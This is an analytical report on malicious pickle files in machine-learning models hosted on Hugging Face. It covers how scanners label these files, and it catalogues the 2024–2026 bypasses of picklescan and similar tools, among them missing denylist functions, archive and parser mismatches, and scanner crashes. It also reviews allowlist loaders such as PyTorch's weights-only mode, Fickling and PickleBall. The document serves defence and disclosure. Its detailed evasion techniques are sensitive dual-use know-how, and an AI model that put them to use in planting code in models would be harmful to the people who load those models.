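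JFrog says the scanner covers pickle and related formats, TensorFlow and Keras models, GGUF, ONNX and configuration files. *Detecting Malicious AI Models*, the documentation for JFrog's commercial scanner Xray, gives a slightly different list that omits ONNX. Xray starts from code that runs during loading, so it may have more difficulty detecting a payload that doesn't run until the first prediction.

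Hugging Face's pages on Guardian and JFrog don't specify what Hugging Face sends to the vendors. This matters little for public models, because the vendors could download the files anyway, and JFrog had been doing so for at least a year. Protect AI reports answering 226 million requests from Hugging Face in 30 days, at about 8 milliseconds each. That is too little time to scan a model of several gigabytes, so these were presumably requests for the results of earlier Guardian scans.

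The last scanner added was VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus programs. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero (2025) announced on 22 October that VirusTotal was continuously scanning all of the site's 2.2 million public repositories, but the process they describe is more limited. When a visitor opens a page, Hugging Face looks up each file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, in VirusTotal's database. If VirusTotal has analysed an identical file before, its verdict appears. Hugging Face doesn't share the file's contents.

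This kind of lookup is good at spotting known malware that someone has uploaded again. It can't identify malware in a file VirusTotal has never seen, and changing a single byte of a known file gives it a new hash. When there is a match, the page links to VirusTotal's public report. Two warnings on the same page may come from the same program. VirusTotal (2025) said it was adding picklescan and ModelScan to its own tools, and Cisco says that ClamAV, which Hugging Face has run since 2022, also runs inside VirusTotal.

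### What each label means

A user now sees several verdicts and one final label. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, worked out how the verdicts relate to the label by uploading test files, with Hugging Face's permission. The team is at Politecnico di Milano and sells no scanner. It had found flaws in Keras and in Skops, a format for models made with the scikit-learn library, and it uploaded exploits for them several weeks after the flaws became public. For comparison, it also uploaded ordinary Keras models with no Lambda layer, a harmless one or a malicious one.

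The final label was always the most severe verdict that any scanner gave. These are the cases where the two commercial scanners disagreed or one of them failed to give a verdict:

| Uploaded file | Guardian | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras exploit that presents a system function as a layer | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| Keras model with a harmless Lambda layer | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
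| Keras model with a malicious Lambda layer, newer format | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| The same in the older H5 format | (empty) | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Keras exploit that switches off the framework's safe mode | Suspicious | Queued | (none) |
| Two Skops exploits | No issue | Not a model | Safe |

"Unsafe" therefore means that at least one scanner flagged a problem. Under this rule, the attack in the first row was labelled unsafe even though only Guardian detected it, but so was the harmless Lambda layer. Users have to open the individual reports to tell a real attack from a false alarm.

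A "Safe" label means only that no scanner returned a worse result. The two Skops exploits received this label even though none of the scanners supported Skops, Hugging Face's own format, which it promotes as a secure way to save models. JFrog wrongly reported that the file was "not a model". Guardian reported "No issue", the same words it uses for a file that it has examined and found clean.

Even the import scanner's "not a pickle" label, which it gives to files it isn't meant to check, can be misleading. When Digregorio and colleagues gave one malicious pickle several different extensions, the scanner recognised it as a pickle under some extensions but not others.

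Qin and colleagues, who collected Hugging Face's verdicts on pickle files in 2026, found files labelled safe, caution and unsafe, as well as files with no valid result. They do not define "caution", the middle grade. The import scan works from lists of safe and unsafe names, so "caution" most likely means that the file imports something on neither list. The label would then reflect the limits of the scanner's lists more than the safety of the file. Guardian's "suspicious" is different because it can mean that the scanner has found code and treats its mere presence as a risk.

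A file with no label may be safe or unsafe. As with ClamAV's badges, the scan may have failed or may be unfinished, and the wait can be indefinite. JFrog's check of one Keras exploit stayed at "Queued" even after the file was uploaded again, so the site never computed a final label. Files with no result can also be of a risky type. Qin and colleagues tested popular files that had no valid result and found hundreds of pickles among them. With VirusTotal, a blank may only mean that nobody has submitted an identical file.

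### Warnings that don't stop a download

None of these labels blocks a download. JFrog noted in 2024 that Hugging Face marked dangerous pickles as unsafe but still let users download and run them. Hugging Face did block one of star23's models after several users reported it, but the block was not an automatic result of the scan.

Qin and colleagues report that the most popular model with a file labelled unsafe gets 600,000 downloads a month. The files they examined with that label were harmless, so the figure isn't evidence of mass infection, but it does show that the label does little to deter downloads.

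Many users never see the warning. In 2024 Protect AI pointed out that a program that downloads and loads a model gets no warning, and much machine-learning code obtains models this way. The website also displayed its warning banner inconsistently at the time. Some repository pages listed a dangerous function beside a file but had no banner at the top.

Someone who works from the command line can request the scan results first. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Is there any way to get model scan results* points to an option that returns the list of files with each file's scan results. Users have to know that the option exists and write their own rule for handling the results, including when they are missing.

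The vendors also sell products that block flagged downloads, which the labels do not do. The commercial version of Protect AI's Guardian does this, as Axios reported at its launch, and JFrog offers a similar product called Curation. Both firms therefore have a reason to stress how much gets past Hugging Face's own checks. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, bought Protect AI in July 2025, according to AppSec Santa's *Protect AI Guardian*.

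The labels affect how comfortable people feel loading models, whether or not they prevent attacks. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had shared or loaded models, and 39 said that using a hub with scanners, such as Hugging Face, would make them more comfortable loading one. The sample is small, and the researchers treat the result as indicative only.

### JFrog's 96% claim

When JFrog's scanner arrived on Hugging Face, JFrog advertised that it "eliminates 96% of current false positives" from the scanners already on the site. JFrog based the figure on its own analysis of the models that Hugging Face had marked unsafe because of pickle scanning. It concluded that more than 96% of them were harmless.

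These are two different claims. Suppose the pickle scan had marked 1,000 models as unsafe. JFrog's analysis would mean that at least 960 of those marks were wrong. Eliminating 96% of the false positives would mean that JFrog's scanner correctly clears about 920 of those 960 models and still flags the other 40 or so. The published analysis is about the pickle scan's errors and doesn't establish that JFrog's scanner performs this well. JFrog also decided which marks were wrong, and if it used its own scanner to decide, that scanner would necessarily agree with the answers.

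According to the press release, JFrog removes more than 96% of the false positives "produced by other scanners", but the analysis covered only marks from pickle scanning. It left out the more than 28,000 models labeled "suspicious", which JFrog discusses in connection with Lambda layers. At least one of those was a legitimate model with 3 million downloads a month.

JFrog blames many of the false alarms on `getattr`, which Hugging Face treated as unsafe wherever it appeared. JFrog's example is a test file that a stranger uploaded under a name declaring that any detection is a false positive. The flagged call to `getattr` only fetches part of a YOLO model. Zhao and colleagues had already counted 3,775 uses of `getattr` in pickled models and found none malicious. This independent finding makes it quite believable that most of the unsafe marks were wrong, although nobody outside JFrog has confirmed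 the 96% figure.

It is less clear whether JFrog's scanner does much better. JFrog criticised its rivals for flagging Lambda layers without reading the code inside. In the Milan test, its own scanner rated the harmless Lambda layer "Unsafe", a stronger verdict than Guardian's, and reported malicious code that wasn't there. The test included only two such files, too few to estimate an error rate, but both were easy cases because the layer did nothing.

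JFrog's examples of threats that others missed also need some care, because one of them was almost certainly a test. It is a Keras model whose Lambda layer opened the Windows calculator. Hugging Face labelled it only as suspicious, which was a real miss and worth reporting, but JFrog describes the model as having "clear malicious intent". It came from an account called MustEr, and in its 2024 post JFrog had identified another MustEr model as an upload by its own research team. The example of a malicious model in the Xray documentation comes from the same account.

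In another, more troubling example, a model that Hugging Face had marked as safe contained no obviously dangerous function, but it fetched a second, malicious model when loaded. JFrog says its scanner catches the import responsible.

A more accurate scanner doesn't necessarily give users a more accurate label. The final label follows the most severe verdict, so adding a scanner can only keep the label the same or make it worse. A clean result from JFrog can't cancel a false alarm from the pickle scan or from Guardian. The false positives that JFrog says it eliminates are gone from its own report, but people who read only the final label still see them.

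## Getting past the pickle scanners, 2024 to 2026

Hugging Face's pickle scan raises many false alarms and, more dangerously, passes some malicious files as harmless. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers found dozens of ways past picklescan, the open-source tool behind that check, and many also worked against other scanners. Nearly all had one of three causes: the denylist lacked a harmful function, the scanner read the file differently from the program that loads it, or the scanner failed to recognise the file as a pickle or crashed on it. Differences in how the scanner and the loading program read a file often lead to a crash, so a few bypasses fit more than one category.

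### Harmful functions missing from the denylist

At the Black Hat Asia conference in 2024, Zhou, a professor at Shanghai University, explained the colours in Hugging Face's list of imports in *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*. Names on the site's safe list appeared in white, those on its unsafe list in red, and everything else in orange. Only red names triggered an alert, so an attacker could avoid an alert by using an orange function that did the same job as a red one. Zhou did this with functions from PaddleNLP, a language-processing library from the Chinese company Baidu. One replaced `getattr`, which was on the red list, and another loaded a second, hidden pickle that held the payload. Five of Zhou's six demonstrations could also spread by uploading the malicious model to the victim's Hugging Face account, where others could load it.

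Zhou advised Hugging Face to treat orange names as unsafe and to extend the safe list after careful review, but did not report a fix. In 2026 Qin and colleagues found the middle grade, "caution", on 2,998 of the 8,859 popular pickle files that had a valid scan result. If "caution" corresponds to orange, as seems likely, Zhou's rule would have put a warning on about a third of those files until someone reviewed their imports.

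Checkmarx, a software security company, tested picklescan's denylist. Its paper *Free Hugs* describes a function in Python's debugger that is equivalent to `exec` and wasn't on the list. The first attempt to use it failed because PyTorch saves models in an older version of pickle, which fetches such a function through `getattr`, and picklescan flags `getattr`. Picklescan let through a file in the newer version of pickle, which names the function directly.

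Picklescan's author soon added the debugger to the denylist, Hugging Face deployed the change, and the maintainers of ModelScan copied it. Checkmarx then evaded detection with asyncio, Python's library for running tasks concurrently, and again with PyTorch's loading function, which even a complete review of Python's built-in modules wouldn't have covered. Picklescan's author added asyncio to the denylist as well. Checkmarx gives no dates but calls the author's replies very prompt.

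Another omission was pip, Python's package installer. A pickle that calls pip can fetch a malicious package from PyPI, so the harmful code doesn't have to be in the model. *Bypassing picklescan*, published in 2025 by Sonatype, a company that tracks risks in open-source software, describes this flaw and three others. According to a separate Sonatype advisory, the pip flaw affected versions before 0.0.21, and all four flaws were fixed by version 0.0.23. Sonatype doesn't say when it reported the flaws either, but it thanks the maintainer for acting shortly after receiving the reports.

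### Searching for functions automatically

People had found those functions by reading code. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), including Zhou, automated the search. They looked for gadgets, which are ordinary functions that happen to contain a dangerous operation. They searched Python's standard library and NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, which machine-learning users often have installed. One gadget is a NumPy function for working with Fortran code that passes part of its input to `eval`, though its name doesn't suggest this.

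The search began with 1,805 functions that contained a risky call. The tool traced how data moved through each function and kept the 447 in which the caller's arguments could reach that call. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, then wrote an exploit for each candidate, and the tool ran it to check whether it had the intended effect, such as creating a particular file. If the exploit failed, the model received the error message and tried again. This produced 104 working gadgets, and the researchers added 29 by hand. Of the 133, 68 could run arbitrary code, and most of the others could read or write files.

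Liu and colleagues tested all 133 against picklescan 0.0.26, ModelScan 0.8.5, Hugging Face's hosted pickle scan and the Protect AI scanner on the same site. Protect AI's scanner missed 89% of them, and the other three missed nearly all.

These miss rates sound worse than they are. Liu and colleagues counted something as an attack gadget only if it was not on the scanner's denylist, so a high miss rate was close to guaranteed. They also counted a gadget as undetected by Hugging Face's scan if the scan listed it among the imports without calling it unsafe. They argue that users can't be expected to judge such lists, which is fair, but listing a gadget without a warning is a different failure from not showing it at all.

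The total of 133 is more informative, but probably too low. The researchers checked 150 functions that the tool had rejected and found eight that looked exploitable. At that rate, the rejected functions would include about 70 more.

### Blocking one name at a time

JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three further flaws in picklescan, one of which undid part of the earlier asyncio fix. The denylist entry matched only the exact module name, so picklescan graded a pickle that imported a function from an asyncio submodule "suspicious" instead of "dangerous", much like Zhou's orange functions. JFrog reported all three flaws on 29 June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed them on 2 September, 65 days later. JFrog published on 2 December and called them "zero-days", a term for flaws that have no fix yet, although the fix had been available for three months.

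Picklescan's record contains several cases like this, in which blocking one name left a close relative available:

| On the denylist | What still got through | Version that closed the gap |
|---|---|---|
| `asyncio` | functions in its submodules | 0.0.31 |
| `operator.methodcaller` | the same function under its internal name, `_operator.methodcaller` | 0.0.34 |
| `Profile.run`, from Python's tool for timing code | `profile.run`, a separate function in the same module | 1.0.4 |

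The fixed versions in the last two rows come from vuln.today's *Picklescan*, a list of the tool's vulnerabilities. Another advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1785*, recommended blocking the affected modules entirely instead of listing individual functions inside them. Version 0.0.33 contains the fix. Blocking whole modules leaves fewer gaps but flags more harmless models.

More gaps followed in 2026. GitLab's *GHSA-9m3x-qqw2-h32h* (2026), an advisory of 2 February, reported that a simple disguise for a call to `eval` worked until version 1.0.1. (GitLab, a platform for software developers, keeps a public database of such advisories.) On 3 March, GitLab's *GHSA-g38g-8gr9-h9xp* (2026) warned that version 1.0.3, then the latest, still allowed at least seven standard-library modules that can run commands or code. Version 1.0.4 blocks them. The modules include `uuid`, which generates identifiers, and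 `_osx_support`, which helps build software on Macs. Liu and colleagues had listed undetected functions from both about seven months before the March advisory.

A second advisory from the same day covers a more serious flaw, which has the maximum severity score of 10 according to OSV's *CVE-2026-3490* (2026). Python's standard library has a function that takes the name of an object as text and returns the object itself. Picklescan didn't block it, so a pickle could use it to fetch any function on the denylist while the scanner registered only the lookup. GitLab's *GHSA-vvpj-8cmc-gx39* (2026) describes this as a universal bypass because it made every entry on the list useless. Version 1.0.4 fixes this flaw too.

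### Files that the scanner and the loader read differently

Picklescan can also miss a function that is on its denylist. In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face that contained a reverse shell but weren't marked "unsafe". In both models the payload came at the start of the pickle and the data after it was broken, so the file as a whole wasn't a valid pickle. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

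To find out how security tools handle broken pickles, the researchers made a harmless one that writes a text file to disk when loaded. Picklescan flagged it. After they inserted one stray instruction just before the end, Picklescan gave an error but no warning about dangerous functions. Python also gave an error when the researchers loaded the pickle, but only after the text file had been written to disk.

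Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so a fault at the end stopped it from reporting anything earlier in the file. Pickle's loader executes each opcode as it reads it, so a payload at the start has already run by the time the loader reaches the fault.

ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours and, by the time ReversingLabs published its findings in February, had changed picklescan to look for threats in broken files. The models were probably tests. Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, thought they looked more like a proof of concept than an active attack. They also used a kind of compression that PyTorch's normal loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them some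 other way.

Other mismatches involved the ZIP archive that PyTorch wraps around its pickles. One of the four Sonatype flaws involved flag bits, which are small settings in the archive's headers. If an attacker changed certain bits, picklescan missed the malicious pickle inside, but PyTorch still loaded it.

File extensions caused a similar problem because picklescan used them to choose how to read a file, whereas PyTorch looks at the contents. Picklescan tried to read a bare pickle with an extension such as ".bin" as a PyTorch archive and returned an error, but PyTorch later loaded the file normally. JFrog reported this flaw along with others in June 2025, and picklescan 0.0.31 fixed them.

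An advisory from 2026 covers a mismatch in how picklescan and PyTorch recognized a file type. PyTorch identifies the type by a fixed number near the start of the file. Picklescan looked for that number written out in the file, but PyTorch runs the first pickle and checks the result. A file whose first pickle calculated the number would therefore be accepted by PyTorch but fail picklescan's check. GitLab's *GHSA-97f8-7cmv-76j2* (2026), dated 18 February, lists picklescan 1.0.3 as the fix. Liu and colleagues appear to have described the same flaw in August 2025, about six months before the advisory.

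### Files that the scanner never recognises or crashes on

The simplest way to avoid a pickle scanner is to upload a file that doesn't look like a pickle. Zhou demonstrated this in 2024 with Stable-Baselines3, a library for training agents by trial and error. The library stores some pickled data as encoded text inside a JSON file, so Hugging Face's scan raised no alert. Another of the demonstration models had a configuration file that pointed the loading software to a malicious pickle in a different repository, and the model itself contained none. Zhou also found that a pickle with a very long file name could escape the scan.

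The nullifAI models were compressed with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which ReversingLabs thinks is the likely reason picklescan missed them on Hugging Face. Their broken pickle files exposed a second weakness in the scanner, which the company confirmed with its own test files.

Two of the Sonatype flaws also involved archives. In one, an attacker could put a second pickle with an unusual extension inside a PyTorch archive. Picklescan skipped the file because it selected files by extension, but PyTorch could still load it. In the other, the archive contained two different names for the same file. This crashed Picklescan, but PyTorch's more lenient ZIP reader still read the archive.

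Liu and colleagues looked for such gaps systematically. They began with the official loading functions of popular machine-learning libraries and traced every "loading path", their term for a route by which a file could reach pickle's loader. Loading a bare pickle is one path, unpacking a ZIP archive and loading the pickle inside is another, and some paths go through two or three layers of archives and compression. The researchers found 22 paths across NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for speech and language models.

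The researchers then tested each path with a payload that calls a well-known system function, which any scanner should catch. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's scanner covered the other three, some only partly, and none of the other scanners did better. Gaps in the denylist can't explain the misses on such an obvious payload, which happened because the scanners never read the pickle.

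Some of the paths the scanners missed are ordinary features. Joblib, which many people use to save scikit-learn models, can save compressed files that still load normally. Others are left over from older software. PyTorch stopped saving models in TAR archives years ago but can still load them.

The same study found nine ways to make a scanner crash on a file that still loads. Seven got past all four scanners, and at least one scanner caught each of the other two. Six of the nine came from Python's built-in ZIP library, which scanners use. PyTorch has its own ZIP reader, which accepts some faulty files that Python's library rejects.

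One of the remaining crashes came from a counting error. When picklescan reached the opcode STACK_GLOBAL, it searched backwards through the file for the two names the opcode needs, but stopped one position short of the beginning. This rarely mattered, because the first position usually holds the pickle version. But the version marker is optional, and if one of the two names was there instead, picklescan found only the other name and quit with an error. ModelScan and Hugging Face's hosted scan had the same flaw, according to GitLab's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), published on 12 August. Picklescan version 0.0.27 corrects the range of the search.

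The last of the three flaws JFrog found also made Picklescan crash. ZIP archives store a checksum for each file, a number used to detect whether the contents have changed. Picklescan stopped with an error if a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch is built with that check turned off, so it loaded the same archive. Picklescan 0.0.31 fixed all three flaws.

Responses to the reports from Liu and colleagues varied. Protect AI accepted some of them, updated its scanner and paid $6,000 in rewards, but still had more than 40 to review when the paper came out. Keras closed one of the paths in version 3.9.0. The TorchServe team, which maintains PyTorch's tool for running models on servers, replied that the path through its archives was an intentional feature. Nvidia fixed one path in NeMo and put off fixing the other for a year because it was "unable to remediate it without rendering the application unusable".

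The scanners have been slow to cover loading paths. In October 2026 Qin and colleagues tried picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling on examples of these bypasses, and none could scan any of them. The researchers also found a new blind spot involving pickle's extension registry.

### Picklescan's 58 vulnerabilities

Publicly reported software flaws usually get a CVE number, which identifies them in the standard catalogue of vulnerabilities. Picklescan's first CVE dates from 26 February 2025, and it had eight by 12 May 2026, according to AKAOMA's *mmaitre314 CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics*. (mmaitre314 is the account of Matthieu Maitre, picklescan's author.) Later in 2026, *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* gave a total of 58.

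Most of that jump comes from delayed paperwork. Another listing, *picklescan*, also has 58 entries and gives dates for 30 of them. All 30 appeared between 23 June and 4 July 2026, but 29 have CVE numbers from 2025, and vuln.today traces nearly all of those to versions older than 1.0. VulnCheck, a company that assigns CVE numbers, seems to have retroactively numbered flaws that Maitre had already fixed. Such delays are common in the record. The universal bypass got its number on 17 June, more than three months after the advisory. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1788* (2026) shows that the counting error reached the Python community's advisory database only in July 2026, almost eleven months after GitLab had listed it.

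The total also depends on how people count. All 30 dated entries are about functions or modules missing from the denylist, and most cover a single function. At least 12 name functions that also appear in Liu and colleagues' list of 133, so that study probably accounts for a good share of the total. Picklescan attracts this attention because its code is public and Hugging Face uses it. A scanner with fewer CVEs may have had fewer people examining it. ModelScan missed nearly all of the same 133 functions.

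Still, the scrutiny wouldn't have produced so many entries if the design had been sound. Researchers kept finding the same type of flaw, often in a function closely related to the one the last fix had blocked. A falling count would also be hard to interpret, since it could mean that the list was nearly complete or that people had lost interest.

None of the 58 is in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. This is only mildly reassuring, because anyone who investigated a successful attack would find a malicious model and might never check which scanner had passed it. The nullifAI models had a working reverse shell and were on the live site when ReversingLabs found them.

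### Can patching end this?

Checkmarx concludes that denylists are not good security and that scanners built on them can't be trusted. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) similarly calls list updates a "soft" patch that treats a symptom. The three main arguments for this view aren't equally strong.

Attackers can test their files on picklescan before publishing them. Zhou's slides show labels that Hugging Face gave to demonstration models while they were still private, so attackers may be able to test against hosted scanners too. How much testing helps them depends on how many usable functions the scanners still miss.

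Attackers seem to have plenty of unblocked functions to choose from. Liu and colleagues found 133 in the standard library and three packages, and PyPI has hundreds of thousands of others. An attacker can also reach a blocked function indirectly through a module that the scanner allows, as *PickleBall* (2025) demonstrated against ModelScan. Someone could in principle review all of Python's finite standard library, but it changes with each release, and so do the packages around it. This is the strongest of the three arguments, and the advisories of March 2026 support it. After more than a year of steady additions, the list still lacked seven modules that could run commands directly.

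The third argument is mathematical. In the 1980s the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every virus. If a perfect detector existed, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself, then spreads if the answer is "harmless" and does nothing if the answer is "virus". Either answer would be wrong, so a perfect detector can't exist.

Pickle's own instructions have no loops or conditions, so they are too simple for this construction. But a pickle can pass any Python program to `exec`, and whether the file is harmful then depends on what that program does. Cohen's result therefore applies to a scanner that allows arbitrary code and tries to judge what it will do.

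Cohen's proof rules out only a scanner that is right about every file. A scanner could still catch every attack if it also rejected some harmless files or, in the extreme case, rejected everything. It is also much easier to tell whether a pickle calls `exec` at all than to tell what the code inside would do. The bypasses described here relied on ordinary engineering failures (missing names, wrong checksums and unfamiliar archives), not on anything like Cohen's program.

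JFrog argues that a well-maintained denylist, backed by a research team, strikes the right balance, because a strict allowlist slows developers down and tempts them to switch the check off. JFrog sells such a scanner, but its point about developers is reasonable. Patches are also useful even if the list is never complete, because each one forces the next attacker to find something new and stops people from copying an attack that is already public. Copying is a real concern, since *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* lists public exploits for 54 of picklescan's 58 CVEs.

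There is some evidence that patches stop copies. Pradhan and colleagues tested eight scanners on a published sample that uses one of Liu and colleagues' gadgets, and six caught it. That overstates the improvement, because picklescan and Hugging Face's scan had already caught this gadget in 2025. Protect AI's scanner missed it then and catches it now. One sample is weak evidence, but the change is in the direction JFrog would predict.

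The effort attackers need is less certain. Finding a new function used to require someone who knew Python's internals well, but Liu and colleagues found 104 working gadgets automatically, using a language model that is now far behind the best ones. Defenders can run the same search and block the results before anyone uses them, though a single function they miss is enough for an attacker. A shared search of this kind would probably still do more for picklescan than waiting for individual reports.

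Crashes and disagreements about format are easier to handle, because a repository can cover many of them with one rule, which is to treat a file as unsafe if its scan fails for any reason. JFrog recommends this rule to companies. It would have stopped the broken pickles, the archives with wrong checksums and most of the crashes that Liu and colleagues found, without anyone having to know about them in advance. Hugging Face doesn't apply it, since people can download files whose scans failed or never finished. The rule wouldn't catch a file that the scanner mistakes for something other than a pickle, because that scan ends without an error. To close that gap, a scanner has to find pickles the same way as the software that loads them. For missing functions, the equivalent rule is to refuse every function that nobody has approved.

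## Loading only approved functions, 2025 to 2026

A gap in an allowlist stops a harmless model from loading, while a gap in a denylist can let an attacker take over the machine. Allowlist errors are much less serious but far more frequent, because almost every file on a model repository is harmless. People who can't load a harmless model look for a way to turn the check off.

The main allowlist tools also put the check inside the loader, so an import that the loader blocks never runs. This leaves much less room for the mismatches between scanner and loader that let broken pickles and unusual archives through.

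### PyTorch's weights-only mode

PyTorch has had such a loader since version 1.13, released in late 2022. The change that introduced it, *Add `weights_only` option to `torch.load`*, limited files loaded in this mode to numbers, text, lists, dictionaries and PyTorch's own array types, but left the mode off by default.

Weights-only mode replaces Python's pickle machine with a stricter one. When a file names a function, the loader checks the name against its list of approved functions. If the name is listed, the loader uses the function it already holds. Otherwise, it stops with an error. The contents of a file never trigger an import. The BUILD opcode works only on arrays, ordered dictionaries and a few other approved types.

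Qin and colleagues reused the list in their own scanner and show how narrow it is. It includes `bytearray`, `complex` and `set` from Python's built-in functions, and two kinds of dictionary from the `collections` module. Most of the other names are number types, such as 16-bit floating point. A pickled complex number such as 3 + 4i would therefore load, but a file that imports `eval` or `getattr` would not.

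The approved functions are enough to load a state dict, a dictionary that maps the name of each layer's weights to an array. PyTorch recommends saving only the state dict and rebuilding the rest of the model from source code. A file that contains the whole model as a Python object fails to load.

### The new default and how people turn it off

In November 2024 the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki announced in *BC-Breaking Change* that weights-only mode would become the default. Programs had shown a warning about this since version 2.4. The notice cited a recent case in which an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, sabotaged training on a large cluster, partly by inserting code into saved models. PyTorch (2025) made the switch in version 2.6, released on 29 January 2025, and acknowledged that it would break existing programs. According to the manual for that version, the default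 does not apply if a program supplies its own pickle module.

When a file fails to load, the error message gives the user two options. One is to turn the mode off, which "will likely succeed" but can let the file run any code. The other is to add the missing function to the list. Both come with a warning to go ahead only if the user trusts the source or the function, but someone downloading a stranger's model has little basis for judging either.

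PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* describes a tool that lists every unapproved name in a file, so that users can review them together. The tool reads the file without loading it, so it misses types created during loading. With some files that contain NumPy data, users still get an error after approving everything on the list. The manual recommends turning the mode off for old files that contain a whole model.

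Some libraries turn the protection off automatically. One is flair, a text-processing library whose models need functions that aren't on PyTorch's list. *PickleBall*, which examined flair closely, describes a flair model that finds names of people and places in English text and has more than a million downloads. The model's instructions use flair's loading function, which disables the protection without asking. Hugging Face's scan marks some of the model's imports as suspicious. The researchers concluded that the model was harmless only after reviewing its operations and then flair's source code by hand. Pradhan and colleagues name two more providers whose models need the protection off: FastAI, a deep-learning library, and Ultralytics, the company behind recent YOLO models.

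An administrator can override such a library with an environment variable, a setting outside the program, that forces weights-only mode on every load. This keeps the protection in place but stops the library's models from loading. A second variable turns the mode off, but only where the program hasn't explicitly set it.

To find out how many models the default would block, *PickleBall* examined the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files and successfully traced 1,426 of them. In 219, or 15.4%, at least one file needed a function that weights-only mode refuses. People had downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Only 36 functions caused all the failures, and many came from well-known libraries such as NumPy and Hugging Face's Transformers. A somewhat longer list of approved functions would therefore cover a lot of models, if someone checked that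 each addition was safe.

### Two flaws in the restricted loader

On 18 April 2025, GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch* (2025) disclosed that a malicious file could run code even with weights-only mode on. The flaw, CVE-2025-32434, affected every PyTorch version up to 2.5.1. OSV's *PyTorch* (2025) rates its severity 9.3 out of 10. Ji'an Zhou, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, found the flaw. Zhou and Song (2025) presented the details in *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters* at the DEF CON hacker conference that August.

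PyTorch's loading function accepts TorchScript files as well as pickle files. TorchScript is a PyTorch format that stores a model together with the program that computes its output. When the function recognised a TorchScript file, it used a separate loader, where the allowlist had no effect because it was part of the pickle machine. Zhou and Song found several flaws in TorchScript and used them to run code, bypassing the allowlist through the same kind of loading path that had defeated the scanners.

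PyTorch closed this path by refusing to load TorchScript files in weights-only mode. The patch, which Fedora adapted for its Linux distribution, also refuses old TAR archives, which Liu and colleagues had found that scanners missed. Both changes make the mode compatible with fewer files, but PyTorch had not been checking either format against the allowlist in the way users assumed.

Version 2.6.0, which also changed the default, fixed the flaw eleven weeks before the advisory, so anyone who had upgraded was already safe. Those still exposed included careful users of older versions who had turned the mode on because PyTorch's documentation described it as safe.

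The other flaw was in the restricted pickle machine itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), dated 27 January, again credits Ji'an Zhou. The loader let a file add dictionary entries to objects that weren't dictionaries, and it didn't properly compare an array's declared size with the data supplied. A malicious file could use these errors to corrupt memory and potentially run code.

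PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes this flaw. Three months before the advisory, PyTorch had added a warning to its manual that memory corruption was still possible in weights-only mode and that a file could still crash the program. Fixes take time to reach people who get PyTorch through their operating system. On its page for the flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, the Linux distribution Debian lists two of its releases as vulnerable, one with PyTorch 1.13.1 and the other with 2.6.0.

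An allowlist therefore works only if the loader enforces it correctly. Still, both flaws were specific bugs that PyTorch could fix once, unlike the gaps in picklescan's denylist.

### Fickling's list

Trail of Bits tested the scanners on Hugging Face by uploading a malicious pickle to its own repository. The file used an import that can replace the expected model with one the attacker has put online. The scanners did not detect it, and the firm has not disclosed the import. In September 2025 it released an allowlist for Fickling, its pickle analysis tool.

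For an import to qualify as safe, it must not be able to:

- run code in any form, including shell commands and text that Python could execute;
- read or change an object's attributes or items;
- import other Python objects or get references to ones already loaded;
- start another round of deserialization, such as loading a second pickle.

These rules exclude `getattr` and the indirect lookups that made picklescan's denylist useless in 2026. They are based on what a function could do in the worst case, so nobody has to guess what a particular file is meant to do.

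To find out which imports people need, Trail of Bits examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular repositories on Hugging Face. Most used the same few imports, and the firm put the innocuous ones on its list. A developer turns on the protection with one line at the start of a program. Fickling then checks imports whenever the program loads a pickle through PyTorch or anything else that uses Python's pickle module, and stops the load if an import isn't on the list. Users can add imports for files they trust.

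In the firm's own test, Fickling caught 100% of the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. The 100% is less impressive than it looks because the firm made the malicious files by injecting payloads into clean ones, and Fickling automatically rejects any payload that needs an unapproved import. The 99% is more useful, but the clean files came from public Hugging Face repositories, as did the files used to build the list of approved imports. People with more unusual models are likely to see more refusals.

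### A separate list for each library

A single list of approved functions has to suit everyone, so if it includes the functions that YOLO needs, a malicious file labeled as a sentence classifier can use them too. PickleBall, developed by researchers at Columbia University and several other institutions, instead builds a separate list for each library.

Publishers rarely release the program that trained and saved a model, so PickleBall has to work from the library's source code. It starts with the definition of the model's class, such as flair's class for labelling words. A Python class can specify a function that pickle should call to rebuild its objects. If the class has one, PickleBall approves that function and examines the types of its arguments. If not, it approves the class itself, then examines its subclasses and the types of its attributes. It repeats this for every class it discovers.

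PickleBall produces two lists, one of names a file may import and a shorter one of functions it may call. For the flair library, it allows 1,186 imports but only 62 calls. Separate lists are useful because a file often needs to refer to a class without calling any function.

Reading source code can't reveal everything a Python program will do, so the lists have gaps. When a file imports an unapproved name, PickleBall's loader inserts an inert placeholder and continues, raising an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. Many files contain leftover training details that aren't needed for predictions, and those files still work.

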